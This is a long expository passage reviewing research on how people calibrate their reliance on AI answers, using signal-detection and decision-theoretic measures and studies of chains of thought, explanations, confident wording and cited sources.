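Calibration also depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose the bookkeeper gives the answers she accepts an 80% chance of being right and those she rejects a 30% chance. With the chatbot that is 50% accurate, her calibration error is about 0.13 and she is overconfident on average. With the one that is 95% accurate, the same ratings give an error of about 0.26, and she is underconfident. Her AUC is 0.65 in both cases.

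In the last column of the table, where the chatbot is 95% accurate, 78.5% of her judgements are correct, but she could reach 95% by accepting every answer. An explanation that made her accept more answers would therefore improve her results, even if it didn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises research on AI advice for often conflating how people rely on a system with how good their decisions are.

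### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the simplest version for people working with automated aids, in which two kinds of case produce impressions that follow overlapping bell curves of equal width. Here the two kinds of case are right and wrong answers, and the impression is how sound an answer seems. Right answers seem sounder on average, and the person accepts any answer that seems sound enough to pass a cut-off.

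Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, describes where the person places the cut-off. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to AI advice:

$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(h) + z(f)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) \approx 0.84$. The bookkeeper's sensitivity is therefore about 0.84, and her criterion is about −0.42. A negative criterion means she leans towards accepting. Neither formula includes the chatbot's accuracy, so both scores are the same in every row of the table.

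Now suppose the chatbot adds a fluent explanation to every answer, and she starts to accept 90% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. Her criterion has moved to −0.86, but her sensitivity is still 0.84, so she is more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Her correct judgements would rise from 78.5% to about 87% with the 95% chatbot but fall from 65% to 61.5% with the 50% chatbot. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 study, may report a real example of this. Explanations improved the study's overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed advice didn't measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

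The best criterion depends on the system's accuracy and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for people looking for errors in AI-assisted work. Rewritten for someone deciding whether to accept an answer, it is

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{\text{value of rejecting a wrong answer} + \text{cost of accepting one}}{\text{value of accepting a right answer} + \text{cost of rejecting one}}$$

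The person should accept an answer if the impression it makes is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one. If wrongly accepting an answer matters as much as wrongly rejecting one, $\beta^*$ is 1 for the 50% chatbot and 1/19 for the 95% chatbot. At 1/19, someone with the bookkeeper's weak sensitivity should accept nearly every answer, including more than 99% of the wrong ones. If wrongly accepting an answer matters 19 times as much as wrongly rejecting one, $\beta^*$ for the 95% chatbot rises to 1, and the same person should accept far fewer answers.

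People can accept many of an AI's errors without having poor judgement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as using a criterion for accepting AI output that is too lenient for the stakes. This definition is better than the rate of accepted errors for judging a person's overall policy, though each accepted error is still a mistake.

The formulas need a correction when people judge only a few answers. If someone accepts all four of the correct answers they see, their acceptance rate is 1 and $z$ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of correct answers, which gives a rate of 4.5/5, or 0.9.

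### When users answer first

Acceptance rates can't show whether the system changed anyone's mind. The bookkeeper may accept a wrong answer because the chatbot misled her or because she already believed it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer each question alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. The table gives one set of results that is consistent with the bookkeeper's acceptance rates for the 50% chatbot.

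| Her first answer | Chatbot's answer | Questions | Final answers that match the chatbot's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the two middle rows, where the person and the system disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

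$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{10}{20} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{25}{30} \approx 0.83$$

The user accepted 25 wrong answers from the chatbot, but she had already chosen 20 of them herself and switched to only five on its advice. Overall, the advice raised her accuracy from 60% to 65%.

A colleague could have the same acceptance rates but very different initial answers and revisions. Suppose he starts with 65 right answers, corrects 20 of 30 errors after right advice, and abandons 20 of 45 right answers after wrong advice. He also accepts 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, but his RAIR is 0.67 and his RSR is 0.56. He finishes with 65 right answers, so the advice did not improve his overall accuracy.

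Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 counted the right and wrong advice that people accepted, 10 used RAIR and RSR, and two assessed whether the system's influence had helped or harmed each decision.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports two simpler measures, which do not depend on whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, here 65%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer, here 15 of 50, or 30%.

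Signal detection scores also change when they include only disagreements, as Berger and colleagues' scores do. In those cases, the bookkeeper accepts 50% of right advice and 17% of wrong advice, which gives her a sensitivity of 0.97 and a criterion of +0.48. She seems too ready to accept advice across all her answers, but is inclined to resist advice that contradicts her. Both descriptions are accurate, so a study that reports a criterion has to state which answers it covers.

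### A benchmark for good reliance

Even RAIR and RSR don't show how well anyone could have done with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker that sees the question, the person's first answer and the system's answer. It doesn't know the right answer, but it knows how likely the person and the system each are to be right in such a case, and follows whichever is more likely to be right.

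Suppose the bookkeeper's 50 disagreements with the chatbot are of two recognisable kinds, 20 about travel expenses and 30 about equipment. The chatbot is right in 16 of the travel disagreements but only four of the equipment ones. The ideal decision-maker would follow the chatbot on travel and the bookkeeper on equipment, and so get 42 of the 50 right (16 + 26). Including the 30 questions that both got right, the ideal decision-maker's accuracy is 72%.

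Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $R_\varnothing$ | Always follow the person or always follow the system, whichever is more accurate overall | 60% |
| Behaviour, $B$ | What the person achieved | 65% |
| Constrained benchmark, $R^m$ | Follow the system as often as the person did, but on the best occasions | 69% |
| Full benchmark, $R$ | Make the best choice in every case | 72% |

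The constrained benchmark follows the chatbot in 15 disagreements, as the bookkeeper did, but all 15 are about travel. The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore the price of relying too much or too little. The gap between the constrained benchmark and her own score is the price of relying on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues express each as a share of the improvement available over the baseline:

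$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{3}{12} = 0.25$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{4}{12} \approx 0.33$$

The bookkeeper gained the remaining five of the 12 available points. By this standard she relies on the chatbot too little, because she follows it in 30% of disagreements when the ideal is 40%. A researcher who looked only at the wrong answers she accepted would conclude that she relies on it too much, and might try to make her more sceptical. She would benefit more from learning that the chatbot is good on travel and bad on equipment.

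The distinction changes the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who suspected that explanations failed to improve people's performance on law school admission questions because they encouraged overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people in the experiment did rely on the system too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from failing to tell when to rely on the system.

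The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different, because the data don't show how often the system would be right on similar questions. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know who was right each time. In the bookkeeper's case, this would raise the full benchmark to 80% and the discrimination loss to 0.5, which would overstate how poorly she discriminates. As a check, they also grouped similar questions, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

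An ideal decision-maker already extracts everything useful from the question and the system's answer, so an explanation derived only from those two adds nothing. Real people miss things, and a chain of thought can help by pointing them out. A retrieved document could help even an ideal decision-maker, because it may contain facts found in neither the question nor the answer.

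## What users do when they are shown reasoning

Before chatbots wrote out their reasoning, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Researchers have since tested whether language models' written reasoning has the same effect.

### Hard exam problems with five kinds of display

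Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. The participants knew enough to follow a solution but usually not enough to produce one. They judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

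The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full chain of thought
- the answer with a reasoning summary, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a post-hoc explanation of why it was right, written by DeepSeek V3
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

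The first two columns below are the paper's acceptance rates. The last two are sensitivity and criterion, calculated from those rates with the standard formulas.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
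| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

### Do chains of thought only persuade?

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. They say that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

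In their figures, people who saw the chain of thought accepted 75.0% of right answers, against 60.4% for people who saw only the answer, but both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers. This doesn't support the reading that the chain only made people more willing to accept answers, without helping them judge, because acceptance of wrong answers would then have risen too. With the answer-only group's sensitivity and the chain-of-thought group's criterion, people would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones.

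False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with the answer alone (47.3%), followed by post-hoc explanations (43.9%) and chains of thought (41.9%). The paper's introduction also reports, contrary to these results, that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust. Compared with the answer-only group, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones not only with the two-sided explanation but also, to a smaller degree, with the summary.

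Chains of thought and two-sided explanations led to almost identical sensitivity (0.57 and 0.54) and the same share of correct judgements, about 60%. The main difference was that the chain of thought lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer, while the two-sided explanation left it the same as when they saw the answer alone.

The better display therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the acceptance rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, people who saw chains of thought would judge about 74% of answers correctly, compared with 67% for those who saw two-sided explanations. With an AI that was right only 20% of the time, those who saw two-sided explanations would do better, at 56% compared with 52%. Two-sided explanations would also be better wherever accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting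 a right one.

All these differences are uncertain. The gap in sensitivity between the chain of thought and the answer alone is 0.42, with a standard error of roughly 0.26 even if every judgement is treated as independent. The evidence for two-sided explanations is no stronger. In one of the paper's analyses, they led to significantly more correct judgements than the answer alone (p = 0.032). In another, the difference was 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The data don't establish that either the chain of thought or two-sided explanations improve discrimination, and they don't justify crediting only one of them with an improvement.

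### What an argument against the answer adds

The post-hoc and two-sided explanations are useful to compare because the same model wrote both after seeing only the question and R1's answer. When the explanation included the case against the answer, users accepted fewer wrong answers (46.9%, down from 58.0%) but also fewer right ones (67.7%, down from 74.0%). Their sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong answers rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, so most of the effect was a general increase in caution.

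An example from the study, in which R1 correctly evaluated an integral, suggests why. The case against R1's answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation, but identified none in the solution. DeepSeek V3 had to produce objections to every answer, so participants couldn't take the existence of objections as evidence that an answer was wrong. They could benefit only by recognising which objections were valid, and that takes some of the knowledge they lacked.

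In an earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read one-sided or two-sided explanations were less confident than people who read retrieved passages. This was true whether their judgements were right or wrong, which again looks more like general caution than an ability to tell which judgements were wrong.

### Feeling that one understands the AI

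After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of post-hoc explanations, 72.4% of two-sided explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of chains of thought. A different model wrote the post-hoc explanations, with no information about how R1 reached its answer. The chains of thought were the only texts that came from R1's own work on the problems.

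Some participants may have taken the question to be about understanding the solution, and a tidy argument written for a reader would rate well on that. Either way, the ratings measure plausibility. A company that relied on them would choose the display with which users accepted wrong answers most often.

People who read a model's actual chain of thought may follow the argument and still be wrong about which parts of it influenced the model. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used experiments on models to establish which steps in a reasoning text influenced a later step, then asked people to pick the influential one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time.

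Participants in Palod and colleagues' study were more likely to accept an answer when they called its chain of thought helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they called the chain unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. A satisfying chain may make people less critical, but participants rated the chain after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

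### When the reasoning contains a mistake

Other researchers planted mistakes in the reasoning to test whether people read it critically. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, each with a sound or a flawed rationale. One answer was that Miami is not on the American West Coast. Its flawed rationale included the false claim that Miami is in California, followed by the true claim that it is on the Atlantic, and ended with the same conclusion.

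People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. They were also slightly less confident after a flawed rationale (5.47 against 5.77 on a seven-point scale). Some participants said they were put off when the answer seemed right but the reasoning contradicted it. The result shows that people notice at least some mistakes in rationales and trust the answer less because of them, but not that rationales help people reject wrong answers. In the Miami case, anyone who rejected the answer because of its flawed rationale rejected a correct answer.

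*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning. The researchers showed each of 800 people one example: a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in other examples the researchers had removed a necessary premise, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether they thought the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

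Participants reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing premise. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing premise they have to work out what the argument needs. Some participants may also have considered the missing premise too obvious to state.

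Missing premises matter most in practice, because Park and colleagues found that they were the most common error in unaltered reasoning chains from six models. Readers can sometimes notice a missing premise, but the influences that hint tests look for, such as a user's suggestion, are even harder to notice because a chain can omit them without leaving a gap in its argument.

Park and colleagues argue that people who agree with a verdict check the reasoning behind it less carefully. The table shows how often participants reported an error when the model's verdict matched the benchmark's label and when it didn't.

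| Reasoning | Verdict matched | Verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing premise | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People found more errors behind verdicts that didn't match the label, but they also reported more errors in sound chains behind those verdicts. Their sensitivity to contradictions was about 1.5 for mismatched verdicts and 1.9 for matching ones. Mismatched verdicts thus made people readier to report an error but no better at finding one. The sound chains are an imperfect baseline, since an argument for a verdict that most people reject may well contain a weak step that the researchers' checks didn't count.

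On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.23 for sound reasoning chains, 2.33 for chains with a contradiction and 2.22 for chains with an invented detail, so the paper's description of trust as following agreement "regardless of flaws" is too strong. People withdraw trust when they notice a problem, but they often don't notice. Among people who saw a flawed chain, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who didn't gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound chains.

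Similarly, when people checked the work of AI agents that operate a computer in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants said they had accepted a wrong outcome because the process seemed reasonable. Many participants also used the process to catch real errors, so hiding it would have removed a useful check.

### Confident wording

Sun and colleagues also gave some rationales an extra sentence expressing certainty or doubt about the reasoning. They assigned these sentences regardless of whether the rationale was sound. People accepted 96% of answers after an expression of certainty, 91% with no such sentence and 84% after an expression of doubt. The 12-point gap between certainty and doubt was larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed rationales. Showing the rationale at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

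Park and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning chains, using words such as "perhaps" to sound hedged and "definitely" to sound confident. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains and 40.5% of confident ones. The researchers interpret this as a confident tone making people less likely to detect errors. But both rates include sound chains as well as flawed ones, so part of the difference may come from fewer false reports of errors in the sound chains.

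In this experiment, tone had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. Two differences from Sun and colleagues' study could explain this. Park and colleagues' cues were single words scattered through the argument, whereas Sun and colleagues' participants read an explicit statement of how sure the model was. Park and colleagues' participants were also judging moral questions, on which they had their own opinions, rather than a matter of fact, where the model's confidence would normally be worth knowing.

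### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues tested wording and length together. Across their experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and they wrote their explanations after choosing an answer. In one set of experiments, each participant read long explanations for some questions (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones for others (24 to 34 words), and just the answer and a statement of how sure the model was for the rest.

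People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with only a statement of certainty, and long explanations made them more confident still. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the statement alone, where 0.5 is guessing. In Hong and Roth's study, people predicting a model's next answer also became much more confident but barely more accurate.

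In Palod and colleagues' study, participants accepted 64.5% of answers shown with full chains of thought, 58.5% of those shown with summaries, and 66.0% of those shown with post-hoc explanations. The difference between full chains and summaries is consistent with the length effect, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the summaries and post-hoc explanations had the same 250-word limit. An explanation that argues for an answer may be more convincing than a neutral account of similar length.

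### The formats people prefer

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. Two studies of layout found that people's preferences were a poor guide too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning, presented in six formats. The most popular format, chosen by 26%, set out a plan and then carried it out. With this format, people found the faulty step in 57.1% of flawed examples and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of sound ones. With a plain chain of thought, the figures were 95.5% and 7.7%.

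Each person judged one example in each format, so the false-alarm rates are based on very few judgements. The rates of 7.7% and 19.2% match two and five false alarms out of 26. The difference in how often people found errors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, though the formats also differed in length and wording.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text with diagrams of the same arguments, in which arrows linked premises, objections and conclusions. The 204 participants answered each question, read a rationale and could then change their answer. On logic puzzles in words, people who saw diagrams followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often than people who saw text, but were less satisfied. On visual pattern puzzles, they liked the diagrams more but rejected right answers 18.6 points more often.

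Wang and colleagues suggest that a diagram of an argument suits a problem that is itself a chain of logical steps, but that in a visual puzzle people have to interpret the diagram's abstract structure and also compare it with the picture. No single layout is best, and choosing by user preference would have led to the wrong layout for both kinds of puzzle. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) found that people rated reasoning divided into separately checkable steps as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought, but these ratings don't establish that people catch more errors when reasoning is divided this way.

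### Why some readers benefited and others didn't

People given post-hoc explanations did somewhat better than guessing in both Palod and colleagues' experiment and Steyvers and colleagues'. Palod and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.44 with these explanations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60 with the models' ordinary post-hoc explanations. Comparing the same kind of explanation on the same scale therefore removes much of the apparent conflict between the studies, in which explanations seemed to help people discriminate in one but not in the other.

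The results differ more in how people did without an explanation. Palod and colleagues' answer-only group saw no indication of how sure the model was, and their score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54. Steyvers and colleagues' shortest explanations still included a statement of certainty. The questions also differed. Someone who knows school mathematics can check some lines of a worked solution, but an explanation of a trivia answer often only adds claims the reader can't check.

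Readers' prior knowledge also seems to matter. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve it. The table shows the share of correct judgements for each reply.

| Participant's reply | Answer alone | Chain of thought | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
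| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

Explanations were associated with better judgements only when participants didn't already know the answer. Those who did know it may have abandoned it after reading an explanation, but the groups were small and participants assigned themselves to them. The paper recommends two-sided explanations for people who are unsure of a problem. Among participants who couldn't solve it at all, those shown the chain of thought made slightly more correct judgements and showed slightly less false trust.

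The result also depends on what people have to do with their judgement. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that expresses its confidence accurately by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, with uncertain wording when confidence was low. Calibration and discrimination both improved. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, they chose no more right answers than before. They had become better at recognising doubtful answers but didn't know what to replace them with. The improvement would help someone who can reject an answer and consult an expert, but might not help someone who has to answer alone.

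## What users do when they are shown sources and evidence

Users who open a cited source can compare it with the answer, but just noticing that a source is there may make the answer more believable, whether or not the source supports it. Experiments on citations usually measure both effects together, so their results depend heavily on how many participants opened the sources.

### Passages or explanations

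*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compared evidence with explanations directly. Each of its 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written to be hard to check. Each of the five groups of 16 participants saw something different. One group read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search had ranked highest. Another read a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. The model, GPT-3.5, is now very old, and it judged 78% of the claims correctly.

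The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people's average accuracy was 73% with passages, 74% with explanations and 59% with the claim alone. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 minute with explanations. But people who read the explanations usually agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong. Some participants said that quotations from Wikipedia had made an explanation convincing, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

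The paper advises people to read the passages, which it calls more reliable. That is good advice for catching the model's errors, but as with two-sided explanations, the better choice depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than passages once the model was right about more than roughly 70% of claims. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. The rates for ChatGPT's errors are rough, since each group made only about 70 judgements on those claims.

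People who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages. Most of those who rejected a wrong explanation said they had relied on the passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right less often than people who saw only the passages (43% against 54%). The study was small, so the difference may be due to chance, but a larger experiment found the same pattern.

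### Explanations and links in one experiment

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from an imaginary AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The response gave an answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable links, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations post hoc, to justify answers the researchers had already chosen.

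The first two columns below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two give the corresponding sensitivity and criterion.

| What Theta's response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
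| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. The researchers took the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. On ordinary questions, people would probably do better with every display.

Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links had little effect on overall acceptance but helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), so links didn't just make people more cautious in general. The improvement was modest, and even with links people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

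Links made people less likely to agree with wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that effect. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% with links alone to 76.9% with both, almost as high as with the answer alone. But agreement with right answers was also highest when people saw both. If these rates held for other systems, people would give more right answers with both than with links alone if the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues make the same point in general terms.

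When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links also raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale and lowered the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Most of these participants had accepted the wrong answer, so much of the extra confidence was probably misplaced.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

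Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, but the answer was still that more than two thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

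ChatGPT produced these contradictions itself while arguing for a false answer; Kim and colleagues hadn't planted them. Because they occurred in only three questions, the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits the earlier fact-checking study, where people who had only an explanation caught its errors mainly by noticing contradictions. In one case from that study, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he had died and been buried in those places.

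Readers can therefore sometimes catch a wrong answer without sources, by noticing contradictions in the response. But about 70% of participants in the larger study accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, and this check doesn't help when a wrong answer comes with a consistent explanation.

### How links helped when so few people clicked

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. Forty-five clicked at least one link in each of the four questions that offered them, and the rest did so in only some of those questions. Overall, participants opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases where they could.

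The table shows the share of participants' final answers that were right.

| | When Theta was wrong | When Theta was right |
|---|---|---|
| No links offered | 19.5% | 72.7% |
| Links offered, none opened | 24.2% | 74.8% |
| At least one link opened | 37.0% | 81.7% |

People who opened a link did best. But when Theta was wrong, people who had links and did not open them also did better than people who had none. This group was three times as large as the group that opened links, so it accounts for nearly half of the total improvement on wrong answers.

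Participants spent longer on questions with links, and Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking. But almost all of the extra time came from participants who clicked the links. Those who didn't click took 1.08 minutes on average, compared with about 1.02 for participants who weren't shown links.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites the low click rate and suggests another explanation, that the benefit may owe more to the credibility of the linked sites than to what the pages contained. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones, because a credible-looking link should make a wrong answer more convincing too.

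The gap of 4.7 percentage points may have a cause other than the links. People who already know the answer have little reason to click and would have been right anyway, so the cases without clicks may include more of them. If so, the people who did click gained more from the links than the table suggests. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance. Early clicks may have affected later cases too, if people who opened a link and found a mistake became more suspicious of the answers that followed.

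Participants were randomly assigned to be offered links or not, but they chose whether to click, and careful people may both click more and make fewer mistakes. The random assignment therefore supports only the overall benefit of offering links. The safest interpretation is that this benefit came mainly from the minority who opened them.

The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, although the researchers didn't check every statement. In written comments, 45 participants said they had overruled Theta when its sources contradicted it. Even so, people who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They would presumably do worse with commercial products, where the cited pages often don't support the claims.

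*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also found low click rates across several chatbots. ChatGPT's users checked references most often, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Users were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. People check much more when someone is watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to talk through their work with ChatGPT on a video call, and these participants checked sources in 64% of cases.

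### Evidence inside the task

Following a link means leaving the page and searching another one for the relevant sentence. Warren and colleagues removed most of that effort by letting participants open the evidence in the same window. The 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims using an AI system's prediction, its stated certainty and two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the prediction, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw a sentence that only restated the prediction and its certainty.

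One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system predicted that this was false, with only 31% certainty. The first document showed that the claim came from a misquoted passage, which originally said that a windmill on a good site could repay that energy in three years or less. Anyone who read this document could accept the prediction despite the low certainty.

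All but three participants opened at least one document of evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than the explanation (52%), the AI's verdict (41%) or their own knowledge (20%). Evidence was the most commonly reported basis for decisions in all three groups, although among people who saw explanations of uncertainty, its lead over the explanation could be due to chance.

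Explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had explanations. In Kim and colleagues' study, people also clicked on links slightly less often with an explanation (24% of the time) than without one (28%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Reading less of the evidence didn't measurably harm people's decisions. They used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, a sensitivity of about 1.0, and the three groups barely differed. In the two earlier experiments, by contrast, adding an explanation to the evidence seemed to draw people towards wrong answers.

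The contrast may be due to the form of the explanations, which quoted specific parts of the documents. The documents were right beside the explanations, so a mismatch was easy to find. Several participants described using the explanations this way. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. Their design can't establish this, because it had no comparison group without the evidence. Participants also chose between using the prediction and asking for more research, rather than making a true-or-false judgement. Asking for more research is an easy way to avoid a wrong prediction without knowing why it is wrong. The researchers had changed the task because people in an early trial with a true-or-false question concentrated on the documents and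 paid little attention to the AI.

The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is short and close at hand. The researchers removed the names of the sources, and participants complained that they couldn't fully trust the documents without them. Some looked for clues to reliability in the format and wording, and took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

### Citations that have nothing to do with the answer

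If people treat a citation as a sign of quality, an irrelevant one should also raise their trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* by having 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions.

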